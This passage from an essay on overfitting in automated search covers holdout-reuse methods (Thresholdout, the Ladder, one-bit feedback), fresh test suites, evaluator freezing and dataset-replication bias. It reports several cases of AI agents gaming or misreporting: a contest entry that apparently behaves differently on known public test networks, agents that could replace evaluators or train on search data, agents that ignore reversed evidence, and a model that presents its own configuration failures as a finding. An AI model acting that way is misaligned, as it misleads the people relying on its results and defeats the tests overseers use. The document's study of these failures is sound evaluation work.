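But 0.5% isn't necessarily the true worst case for Robusta's rules. MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of a rule, and the team had no automatic way to produce one for code written by a language model. The team therefore found counterexamples only for the starting rule and reused them throughout the search. A new rule can handle all of those counterexamples and still have other weaknesses that the 1,500 inputs don't expose. RAISE avoids this problem by searching for inputs on which the current best rule does badly, although its search is random and can miss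 failures that mathematical analysis would find.

A separate test on a larger network suggests that the gain depends on the setting. The team took a rule evolved on a smaller network and analyzed it on one with 196 nodes. The worst shortfall fell from 46% with the starting rule to 27% with the evolved one. This improvement is useful but much smaller than on the original network, where the evolved rule reduced the shortfall to 0.5% of the starting rule's.

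Specialist rules are easier to use here than in online packing because the operator knows the traffic demands before choosing routes. The operator can pick a rule to suit them, or run several rules in parallel and keep the best result.

### When a specialist rule is enough

A rule that fails on Sim and colleagues' 12 datasets may still be the right one to use. The datasets are academic benchmarks, and no real workload is a mixture of them. If a warehouse's items always follow the training distribution, the rule's poor performance elsewhere doesn't matter there, and the distribution gap F − D, in the earlier notation, is zero.

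Cost used to be an argument against specialized rules. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment and argue that gains on a narrow range of lists must justify that cost. The RAISE team estimates that an EoH run costs about $1.78 in model fees, so a user could afford to evolve a new rule whenever the item sizes changed.

The cost of using the wrong rule can still be high. Suppose all lists need about the same number of bins, and a share q of them differ from the training lists. FunSearch's Weibull rule saves 4.14 − 0.69 = 3.45 percentage points over BestFit on familiar lists of 5,000 items. If the unfamiliar lists resemble Sim and colleagues' benchmark collection, the rule loses 113.21 − 5.85 = 107.36 points on them. It is better than BestFit overall only if

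3.45(1 − q) > 107.36q,

which requires q to be below about 3%. A rule that behaves like FirstFit on unfamiliar lists could tolerate a much larger share.

Anyone defending a specialist rule therefore has to show that the conditions of use match the training conditions closely enough. For bin packing, this means comparing item sizes, bin capacity, list length and order of arrival, preferably over a period long enough to include seasonal changes. The rule should also beat a simple rule tuned to the same conditions, not just BestFit. If the user has several specialist rules, the test has to include the method for choosing among them.

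Such a test is easy to run for bin packing. As long as the packing doesn't affect which items arrive next, a warehouse can record its arrivals and replay them with the specialist, BestFit and a tuned simple rule. The recordings must come from after the rule was finished, and if the warehouse revises a rule in response to the results, it needs new recordings to test that rule again.

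## Scoring methods that limit what a search learns from held-out data

A team with only one batch of patient records may have to test many models on the same held-out rows. Each score reveals something about those rows, so later scores become less trustworthy. Some scoring algorithms let a search reuse held-out data by revealing less each time. When new instances are easy to get, as in a warehouse that records new arrivals every day, it's simpler to give the search ordinary scores and then test the final candidate on instances that didn't exist during the search.

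### Thresholdout

If a model scores about the same on training data and held-out data, the search doesn't need to see the held-out score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, built an algorithm called Thresholdout on this idea. The search can see the training set but can reach the held-out set only through the algorithm. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. For each model, Thresholdout works as follows:

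1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the difference is at most T plus a random amount, it returns the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise, it returns the held-out accuracy plus some random noise and reduces B by one.
4. Once B reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose T is four percentage points. For a model with 86% accuracy on the training set and 84% on the held-out set, the answer is usually 86%, which reveals only that the held-out accuracy is probably within about four points of that. If the training accuracy is 99% instead, the answer is close to 84%, and the search uses up one unit of its budget.

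The noise hides individual rows. Replacing one of n held-out rows changes an accuracy by at most 1/n, and the noise is much larger than that, so the replacement barely affects the probability of any answer. This property is called differential privacy, and computer scientists first developed it to protect personal records. A search that can learn almost nothing about individual rows can't overfit to them, however it combines the answers.

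Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen error τ of the true accuracy until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with n, provided that the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than n². But the guarantee needs a very large held-out set. For m queries and a failure probability β, the proof uses T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/β)). For typical values, it then needs about

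n = 16B/(στ)

rows. With 50 queries, a budget of 7, an error of five points and 95% confidence, σ is 0.000063 and n is about 36 million.

Dwork and colleagues don't intend these settings for direct use, and they used looser ones in their own experiment. They generated 10,000 training rows and 10,000 held-out rows, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier that took a vote over the 500 with the strongest training correlations. The classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets and about 50% accurate on fresh data. When the analyst could access the held-out set only through Thresholdout, with T set to four points, this overfitting essentially disappeared. In a second version, where 20 attributes were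 weakly predictive of the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Thresholdout works poorly with models that fit their training data almost perfectly. If every neural network in a search has 100% training accuracy and about 85% held-out accuracy, every query uses a unit of budget, and Thresholdout stops answering after B models. The proof doesn't require the first estimate to come from the training set, so a Kaggle agent could use its search-set score instead and query the selection set through Thresholdout. Thresholdout would then use up budget mainly when the two scores diverged, which is the overfitting that the organiser wants to catch.

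### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for competition leaderboards. It estimates only the accuracy of the best submission so far. The organiser chooses a step size η. If a new submission beats the last released score by more than η, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it releases the old score again.

For example, suppose η is one point and four submissions have accuracies of 84.2%, 84.9%, 85.3% and 85.1%. The leaderboard shows 84%, 84%, 85% and 85%. The second submission beats the released score of 84% by 0.9 points, and its entrant learns only that this improvement was too small to count.

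The guarantee comes from counting the possible histories of released scores. Each release raises the score by about one step, η, so there can be at most about 1/η releases. The logarithm of the number of possible histories after k submissions is then roughly (1/η) ln(k/η), compared with k ln n for full scores. A larger step allows fewer histories but makes the scores coarser. Blum and Hardt prove that with the best step size, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

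Earlier results showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries. The Ladder avoids this limit by giving no estimate for submissions that don't clearly improve on the best one, but its guarantee is weak for small datasets. With 5,000 rows, 50 submissions and 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of about 18 points, even with the best step size.

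For practical use, Blum and Hardt offer a version that calculates the step from the data. It releases a score if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where n is the number of rows and s is the standard deviation of the row-by-row difference in loss between the new submission and the previous best. With 4,000 rows, the new model has to be ahead by about 0.2 percentage points if exactly one of the two models is right on 2% of the rows, and by about 0.7 points if that happens on 20% of them.

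Blum and Hardt describe this rule as mainly heuristic, since it ignores both the number of tests and the entrants' use of earlier feedback. It still withstood the majority-vote attack, even after they adapted the attack to combine only the random lists that had raised the released score. Each success raises the score that the next list must beat, so only about log k of k random lists succeed, too few for an effective vote.

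The method also did little harm to the rankings on real data. When Blum and Hardt used it to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the top ten barely changed. The sixth and eighth entries swapped places on the private leaderboard, and three entries changed order on the public one. These differences weren't statistically significant. But the competition had shown little overfitting, so the test couldn't show a benefit.

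An entrant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, because each account receives its own sequence of released scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of rows needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts. With the same number of rows, eight accounts would roughly double the error bound. The same problem arises if a developer runs eight agents in parallel, each with its own Ladder, and pools what they learn. Blum and Hardt suggest attaching a Ladder to each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team, which doesn't rely on each entrant having only one account.

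### One bit per query

Bertran, Roth and Wu reduced the feedback further. In their version of the Ladder, the agent learns only whether a model beat the best one so far on the search set, by any margin. Before the run, the organiser fixes the maximum number of queries, T, and of improvements, K, and the run ends when it reaches either limit.

Suppose an agent may submit four models. The first always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier model to beat. The second improvement, if there is one, comes on submission 2, 3 or 4. Given the training data and the agent's random choices, each of these three cases determines one model. So only three models could be the second improvement, and those three are the same whatever rows are in the search set.

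In general, the number of models that could be the j-th improvement is

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1),

the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining T − 1 queries. The usual union bound now applies to a fixed list of N_j models. If the total chance of failure is δ, divided equally among the K possible improvements, the measured score of the j-th improvement is within

ε_j = √(ln(2K·N_j/δ) / (2n))

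of its true score. The table gives this margin for Bertran and colleagues' main example, which has 5,000 rows, 50 queries, up to 7 improvements and 95% confidence.

| Improvement | Possible models | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

The margins hold for all improvements at once. If the intervals of two models don't overlap, the later model is truly better, at the stated confidence. For classifiers with high accuracy, a more precise inequality gives narrower intervals. At 94% accuracy on 5,000 images, the interval for the seventh improvement runs from 2.5 points below the measured score to 2.0 points above it, instead of 4.7 points either way. On the five classification tasks, scores on the search set and a separate holdout differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, which is within these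 intervals.

The bound is much weaker for long searches. With 1,000 queries and 50 improvements, the margin at the last improvement is about 14 points for 5,000 rows, and getting it back to 4.7 points would take about 45,000 rows. The guarantee is also valid only if the organiser chooses both limits before seeing any results.

Bertran and colleagues ran Claude agents on eight datasets, three times each with full scores and three times each with one-bit feedback. On all eight, the agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly exceeded the others on the holdout. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents mostly choose between very different strategies, with effects large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. The agents also had the training data, so they could have set some of it aside and measured detailed scores themselves.

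One-bit feedback may work less well late in a search, when improvements are small. Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 85.0% scores 86.0% by chance. A later model with a true accuracy of 85.6% scores 85.7%, and the agent learns only that the later model failed. With full scores, the agent would see that the two models were close and could keep both. Evolutionary systems also need scores to rank candidates and pick parents. They could take full scores from one set of rows and use one-bit feedback from a second set to decide which candidate to submit.

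### Testing whether a result survives compression

Bertran and colleagues also tested how much information has to come out of a search. They let an agent search with full scores. Each time it reached a new best score, a second agent read its notes and code and wrote a description of at most 32 tokens, about two dozen ordinary words or a line of dense shorthand. A fresh agent then built a model from the description and the training data, without seeing the code or the search set.

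A copy passed if its search-set score was within 5% of the original's in relative terms. Copies passed at 38 of 41 checkpoints, failing twice on ImageNet and once on CIFAR-10, another set of labelled images. The pass rate was the same with descriptions of 64 tokens. On the six datasets where the team tried an empty description, agents did only about as well as the original agent's first model, so the descriptions conveyed real information.

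The match between copy and original is stronger evidence than the formal bound. With a 100,000-token vocabulary, there are so many possible 32-token descriptions that the bound's margin for 5,000 rows is about 20 points. The bound also applies to the copy, not to the original model. Bertran and colleagues point out that most token strings would never occur as descriptions, so giving more weight to likely ones should tighten the bound, but they leave that for future work.

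To see whether the test detects overfitting, the researchers made agents overfit. These agents could read the examples and answers in the search set, and were told that their sole objective was to maximize the score. Some search sets were also much smaller than before, with only 200 images for CIFAR-10. On every task, agents trained on the search data.

At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the search-set score was more than 10% better than the holdout score in relative terms. Fresh agents given 128-token descriptions failed to reproduce the search-set score at each of these 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. A description might include an instruction to train on the search data, but the fresh agent doesn't have those data, so it can't reproduce the benefit.

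The test would probably miss mild overfitting. For a model with 94% accuracy, the 5% allowance is 4.7 points, which is larger than most selection effects measured in Kaggle competitions. A reproduction can also fail without overfitting, for example because a useful detail didn't fit into the description. If one checkpoint in ten were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, only about half of the flags would be correct. Each check also requires a new training run.

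### Why memorized data escapes the bound

The one-bit theorem assumes that the search set influences the agent only through the yes-or-no answers. That assumption is false if the agent's language model saw the search set's labels during training. The agent could submit the memorized labels as its first entry and score 100% before receiving any feedback. The theorem's margin for a first submission is 2.4 points, but the program's accuracy on new rows might be lower than its score by much more than that.

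The count of possible histories is still correct in this case, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to each model, because it requires the rows to be a random sample chosen independently of the model. Restricting feedback can't restore that independence, because the information reached the agent before the first query. The same problem occurs if an agent downloads a pretrained image classifier whose training data included the search set. Bertran and colleagues banned pretrained models on ImageNet for this reason.

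Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that memorization drove their results. The agents improved over many iterations instead of starting with their best model, and the copies got worse when descriptions were very short. These observations make wholesale recall unlikely but don't rule out partial recall. The small gap between search and holdout scores is also weak evidence against memorization, because most of the datasets were public and the team often made the two sets by splitting a public test set in half. A model that had memorized the whole test set would do equally well on both halves. The gene-expression data are a better check because the team generated them, and one-bit feedback was sufficient there too. For real data, they recommend collecting rows after the language model's training has ended.

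### Generating a new test suite

When a program can generate instances, the organiser can let entrants search freely and still get an unbiased final score. The Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety, and the competition platform AIcrowd used this approach in a 2026 contest. Entrants wrote programs that read the weights of a randomly generated neural network and estimated the average output of each neuron in its last layer. AIcrowd scored these estimates against averages over a very large number of random inputs and gave a bonus for using less computation.

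Alignment Research Center's *WhestBench 2026* (2026) includes public networks with their reference answers, so entrants could easily overfit. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the organisers ran each first-phase submission on 50 public and 50 private networks and watched for differences between the two scores. After the phase ended, each team could pick up to two submissions for the organisers to run on a new suite generated from unused private seeds, and only the scores on that suite would determine the prizes.

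The contestant who started *Phase 1 final evaluation question* had noticed an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, and considered this very unlikely to happen by chance. The program may have recognized the public networks and treated them differently. If so, doing that would not help it on the new suite.

A new suite is so effective because the final program can't depend on instances that don't exist yet. The ordinary bound for a single model then applies, no matter how many queries came before. The table compares the worst-case margins at 95% confidence for an accuracy measured on 5,000 rows after 50 submissions.

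| Method | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|
| Full accuracy scores on the same rows | 21 points |
| Ladder with the best step size | 18 points |
| One-bit feedback, any number of improvements | 6.1 points |
| One-bit feedback, at most 7 improvements | 4.7 points |
| Any feedback during the search, then one test on 5,000 fresh rows | 1.9 points |

Testing 100 finalists on the same fresh rows would raise the last figure to only 2.9 points, as long as nobody revised a program after seeing its result. The first two figures are far larger than the gaps researchers have measured, so the table compares guarantees rather than expected errors.

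The new suite also has to be large enough to separate close entries. skye_nygaard (2026) reports that one submission averaged 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ on the public networks, where lower is better. Its scores on individual networks ranged from 0.36 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.11 × 10⁻⁷, and the middle half fell between 0.98 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.94 × 10⁻⁷. With this spread, the average over 50 networks has a standard error of at least 7%. Comparing two programs on the same networks cancels some of the variation, but separating entries that differ by a few percent may still take many more networks. AIcrowd planned to choose the size of the suite after seeing which submissions were eligible, and to generate extra networks to settle close finishes.

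The new networks came from the same distribution as the old ones, with the same ranges of width and depth. The final test could therefore detect a program that had stored the public answers, but not one that works only on networks of those sizes.

### Freezing the method before the final test

A secret test set isn't enough if an agent can still change its program after the test begins. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, describe a system that prevents this. Scientist World consists of 1,000 research tasks that AI agents built from published papers. In each task, an agent tries to beat the paper's method, either by starting from its code or by designing a new method from scratch. The final evaluation has four steps:

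1. The agent develops its method using a visible evaluator. Its workspace doesn't contain the hidden test files.
2. When the agent declares that it has finished, the system checks that it has produced all the required scores.
3. The system makes the folder with the agent's method read-only.
4. Only then does it copy in the hidden evaluator from a clean source and run it on the frozen method.

Adding the evaluator only after the method is final prevents an agent from tuning its method to the evaluator or replacing it with one that gives higher scores. Test scores don't exist until then, so nobody has to trust the agent's software to discard them, as they must with CobraAgent.

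The one exception is when the hidden test crashes. The agent then has five turns to fix problems such as missing software while its method stays frozen. If that fails, it gets three more turns in which it may edit the method. The hidden data and the evaluator remain protected, and the system marks the run. Without this exception, a mismatch in file formats could waste hours of work. But the agent presumably learns something from the failed test, so it would be sensible to report marked runs separately.

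Lu and colleagues tested agents on ten tasks. Scores rose on the visible data but fell on the hidden data in 8% of the runs that started from the paper's code and 5% of those that started from scratch. Some of these reversals could be chance, since a method with no real effect will often score slightly better on one set and slightly worse on the other. The visible score was a useful but imperfect guide to the hidden score, with rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.69.

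The leaderboard averages the visible and hidden scores, so it makes less use of the hidden data than it could. A method that scores 100 on the visible data and 0 on the hidden data ties with one that scores 50 on both. Ranking by the hidden score alone would put the second method first, and the visible score would still be useful as a diagnostic.

Freezing a method protects only the run in which it is frozen. Lu and colleagues also used hidden scores from finished runs as rewards to train a small language model to propose research ideas. The hidden data from those runs had then shaped the model and could no longer test it independently. The team avoided this problem by evaluating the model on ten papers kept out of its training.

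### When new instances are unavailable

A program can generate new packing lists and random networks for testing, but not new records of real patients. Doing well on simulated records would only show that a model can predict the simulator. Real new data for forecasting hospital admissions arrive only as time passes. Newly collected data of the same kind can also come from a slightly different distribution, which Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out for their new image sets.

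Research tasks can also run out of datasets. A Scientist World task uses 1.6 datasets on average. Its hidden evaluator can score a method on held-out examples from those datasets but rarely on a new dataset, so the score usually doesn't show whether the method would work on other datasets. In such cases, the best available option is often to restrict feedback on the existing data and keep a final test set unused until the end.

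A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of accuracy but leaves fewer rows for training. Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled rows and a model with about 90% accuracy. With 1,000 rows in the test set, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. Cutting it to 0.9 points takes 4,000 rows, which leaves 6,000 for training instead of 9,000. If the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training rows, it rises from 10% to about 12.2%.

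After the test, the team can retrain the chosen recipe on all 10,000 rows. The final model will probably be better, but no untouched rows are left to measure it, so the team has to assume that the recipe works at least as well with more data. AIRA2 skips this retraining and so trains on fewer rows. A generator avoids this trade-off by producing new instances, but the team has to compute reference answers for them.

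Secrecy also makes faults in the evaluator harder to find. Outsiders who can't read the scoring code can't notice that it fails to check whether every transaction is in the schedule. The AIcrowd contest kept only the private networks and their seeds secret. Entrants had the scoring rules and tools for running the evaluation, so they could look for errors without learning anything about the final instances.

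## What a drop on new data does and does not show

A finished candidate often scores lower on new instances. The size of the drop doesn't show how much of it the search caused, because the new instances may be harder. The best-studied example involves two image collections that researchers had reused for almost a decade.

### New test sets for old classifiers

In 2019, Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to build new test sets of 2,000 and 10,000 images. Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

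If the obvious explanation, reuse of the old test sets, were correct, newer models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the same images. The table compares the best model on each collection with a much older method.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
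| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

The best models lost less accuracy on the new images than the older ones did, and the ranking of all the models hardly changed. On average, each extra point of accuracy on the original test set came with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet images.

The CIFAR-10 figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model with 98% accuracy has few borderline images to start getting wrong. Recht and colleagues account for this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed and every image becomes harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls equally for all classifiers.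 It fell by 0.45 for both CIFAR-10 models in the table, so uniformly harder images would explain their losses. On ImageNet, it fell by 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for the best model. Mild overfitting could cause this small difference, but so could a change in the spread of difficulties.

Small changes in how people choose test images can greatly affect difficulty. For each ImageNet candidate, Recht and colleagues measured the selection frequency, the share of annotators who picked the image as an example of its category. They built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the most frequently selected images, 3.2 points lower on images with a selection frequency above 70%, and 11.8 points lower on images matched to the original selection frequencies.

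None of this rules out the possibility that reusing the test set inflated every model's score equally. If years of tuning had added two points to each score, the ranking and the gains would look the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that testing for it would probably require a new test set from exactly the same distribution as the old one.

### A bias in the matching

The matched ImageNet set should have been about as easy as the original, since its images had similar selection frequencies, but it was harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why.

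They compare the problem to matching coins from two piles, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand lands heads every time and looks just like a rigged one. In the next ten flips, such a coin will land heads five times on average.

The original study had about ten annotators per image, and the pool of new images contained many poor examples. Some of these got into the test set because the annotators who happened to see them were unusually generous. The same selection effect favors programs that score well by chance in a search.

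Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the problem with a simple model. Under one choice of settings, if n annotators judge each image, a share n/(n + 4) of the selected images follows the intended distribution and the rest resemble the unfiltered pool. The share that resembles the pool is 29% with ten annotators and 9% with 40.

The team then showed both sets of real images to 40 new annotators each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the first study had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for this difference and for the remaining noise, Engstrom and colleagues attributed 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop to selection frequency, which left 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

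After the correction, each extra point on the original test set came with 1.01 (±0.09) extra points on the new one. It is no longer clear that gains are larger on new images, but they still carry over almost in full. The remaining 3.6-point drop could come from overfitting, from other differences between the images, or from bias that the correction missed. For example, two groups of annotators, years apart, had approved the original images, while only one group had approved the new ones.

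Bad labels can also cause a drop. CIFAR-10.2 is a test set from a second replication of CIFAR-10, with different annotators. *Deephys* (2023) reports that accuracy is about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, and that the new set contains many mislabelled or difficult images. Checking the labels of a few hundred images that the model got wrong is an easy first step after any large drop.

### Comparing the candidate with a baseline

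A team with a single candidate can use the same reasoning if it also scores an untuned baseline, which is a program that nobody adjusted using the search set. This could be a standard model with default settings or, in bin packing, BestFit. In the following example, the search set and the fresh instances come from the same source.

| | Search set | Fresh instances | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
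| Candidate | 86.0% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| Untuned baseline | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Candidate's lead | 6.0 points | 4.5 points | 3.0 points |

The candidate lost eight points in total but kept half of its lead over the baseline. The baseline's score didn't change on the fresh instances, so they were probably no harder than the search set, which suggests that the candidate's 1.5-point loss there came from overfitting during the search. On the new source, the candidate lost another 6.5 points and the baseline lost five. By simple subtraction, five points of the candidate's loss there came from harder data and 1.5 from its fit to the old source.

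How much of the drop is attributed to harder data depends somewhat on the scale. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, data hard enough to lower the baseline from 80% to 75% should lower the candidate from 84.5% to 80.2%. The candidate scored 78.0%, so 2.2 points of its drop are attributed to its fit to the old source, compared with 1.5 points on the raw percentage scale.

Sampling error matters more. For a lead L measured on n instances, the standard error is √((d − L²)/n), where d is the share of instances that exactly one of the two programs gets right. If d is 12% and each set has 2,000 instances, the standard error is about 0.8 points. The final lead of 3.0 points is nearly four standard errors above zero, so the candidate is almost certainly better than the baseline on the new source.

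The causes of the shrinkage are much less certain. The difference between two leads has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so either of the 1.5-point steps could be due to chance. Detecting a 1.5-point step with 80% probability, at 95% confidence, would take about 8,200 instances in each set, and a 2.2-point step would take about 3,800.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. If the baseline learned from the old source's training data, part of its drop in score may come from fitting that source rather than from the new instances being harder. Using two or three different kinds of baseline makes this easier to notice.

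### Signs of each cause

| Cause | What happens to the candidate's lead | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| Selection noise | Shrinks on fresh instances from the old source, but no further on a new source | Score both programs once on fresh instances from the old source |
| Leakage | Disappears wherever the leaked information is missing | Remove the suspected route and score both programs again |
| Fit to one distribution | Holds on fresh instances from the old source, but shrinks on a new source | Change one property at a time, such as the minimum item size |
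| Harder data | Stays about the same while both scores fall | Score the baseline on the new instances |

Scoring the baseline on the new data should come first, because it usually takes only one extra run. If the baseline's score falls as much as the candidate's, the team may not need the other tests.

Selection noise and leakage can both shrink the lead on fresh instances, but the effect of selection noise is limited. In the earlier calculation, the best of 1,000 equally good programs gained about three points by chance on 2,000 rows. A loss of ten points therefore suggests a leak, a scoring bug or a search that adapted strongly to its feedback.

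Shuffling the labels is a simple test for some leaks. A team randomly reorders the answers across all the labelled rows and reruns the candidate's training script. No program can reliably predict shuffled answers, so a validation score well above chance means the script is using the validation answers. This test would catch target encoding done before the split, but it would miss speakers who appear on both sides, because shuffling also breaks the link between a speaker and the answers.

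When a team cannot generate instances with a chosen property, it can divide its fresh data by hospital, scanner or patient age. A candidate whose lead comes from only one group is likely to lose that lead on a source where the group is rare. With many groups, however, some leads will look unusual by chance.

A gap between scores on two test sets that stays constant throughout the search suggests that one set is harder, while a gap that widens suggests that candidates are fitting one of them. In *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), the public and private scores of published competition code mostly move in parallel, although both vary considerably.

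### When the score doesn't drop

A stable score on new data is weak evidence against overfitting if the new instances have the same fault as the old ones, such as overlapping speakers or the same minimum item size. Adding more instances from the same source makes the score more precise without correcting the fault.

Easier new data can also hide an inflated score. If the search had inflated a classifier's ImageNet score by two points, a test on the most frequently selected images would have shown almost no change, because models scored about two points higher on those images on average. A baseline would also help here, since its score should rise on easier images.

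Small test sets also miss moderate losses. With 2,000 instances in each set and the same disagreement rate as before, the 95% margin on a change in the lead is about 2.1 points, so a result of "no significant drop" would be compatible with losing two points of a six-point lead.

### New datasets in 23 disciplines

*ScienceClaw* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a self-improving agent against a baseline, which is a frozen copy of the starting agent. As the self-improving agent works through research tasks, it edits its own library of instructions and tools, but its language model stays the same. An edit is kept only if it fixes the original problem again and improves the results on separate validation tasks.

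In each of 23 disciplines, both agents were tested on 64 new instances from the familiar dataset and 64 from a different one. On the unfamiliar datasets, the evolved agent's score was 11.73% worse on average, and the frozen agent's was 16.06% worse. The evolved agent's relative lead therefore grew from 12.25% to 16.45%. If its library had merely fitted the familiar datasets, that lead should have shrunk.

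A relative lead can be misleading because it grows when the baseline's score falls. On the familiar programming problems, the frozen agent solved 49 of 64 and the evolved agent solved 56. On the unfamiliar ones, they solved 24 and 29, respectively. The relative lead rose from 14% to 21%, even though the difference fell from seven problems to five. But the falling baseline isn't the main reason for the overall result, since the absolute lead also grew in 18 of the 23 disciplines in the published scores.

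A baseline is useful even when a score rises. In the health results, the evolved agent scored 0.551 on the familiar dataset and 0.780 on the unfamiliar one. The frozen agent's score also rose, from 0.497 to 0.683, so most of the evolved agent's increase came from the unfamiliar dataset being easier.

Without the separate validation tasks, the agent kept only 59% of its average gain over the frozen copy. Removing this safeguard, or either of two others, did 2.4 to 2.8 times as much damage on the unfamiliar datasets as on the familiar ones, so a test on familiar data alone would have underestimated how much the safeguards helped.

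These results come from a single final version of each agent, so they don't show how much another run would differ. A difference of five problems out of 64 could easily be luck, but luck is a poor explanation for the average difference because the direction is consistent across disciplines. The datasets within a discipline may also share conventions that a real research problem wouldn't follow.

### Changing the evidence

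A new dataset may fail to reveal that an agent isn't using the data at all. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this with 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made three kinds of altered data:

- In the first, they reordered the cells and genes and renamed identifiers, which should leave the answer unchanged.
- In the second, they removed the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting a gene.
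- In the third, they reversed the evidence so that it supported a different answer.

A statistic chosen in advance confirmed each change, so the correct response to every version was known. An answer earned credit for following the evidence only if it was right on the original data, reversed when the evidence reversed, and either changed or came with a warning when the evidence was missing.

The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data, but they also answered 83% correctly with no data. Only 41% of their answers met the stricter standard. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene PECAM1. The agent noted that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left", and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

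A new set of questions about well-known biology would not expose this problem, because the agent's background knowledge would help there too. Inspecting a single run also cannot show whether the problem is present, because two agents can take the same steps and give the same answer on the original data, yet respond differently when the data change.

Hiding the gene names made the cause clearer. On ten questions about genes, it cut accuracy without data from 87% to 27% but barely changed accuracy with data. It also raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyze the data, but when the names were visible, they often relied on what they already knew.

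Keeping the original answer isn't always a mistake, since a biologist might reasonably suspect a labelling error if a dataset contradicted decades of research. But most of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal contained no mention of a conflict. The sample is also small, and many benchmark questions don't have evidence that a researcher can reverse so cleanly.

The same test exposes a fault in the evaluator. The benchmark's answer key stayed the same when the evidence was reversed, so an agent lost credit for following the new data. In nearly nine out of ten comparisons, a run that followed the reversed evidence scored lower than one that ignored it. A search guided by this score would therefore favor agents that ignore surprising data.

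### Grading the work itself

An agent that uses its data correctly may still not do the work researchers want. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tests this on tasks from its own staff, such as planning experiments and designing graphics. People grade the results against the standard it expects of its employees.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. Leading the index therefore did not mean that a model could do the staff's work.

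Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led an earlier round in October, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They count that as a failure because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. The round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so its averages can't reliably separate models with similar scores.

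These results don't show that the models overfitted to benchmarks. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why a model's benchmark scores can differ from its performance on real work. One is that developers sometimes train models for a benchmark, which is a form of overfitting. Another is that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and a model can have real skill at those but be worse at tasks that need judgment. New benchmark questions would help detect the first problem but not the second.

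In one task in the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An exact score can miss this kind of mistake, because a program that checked the reported percentage against the logs would have found no error.
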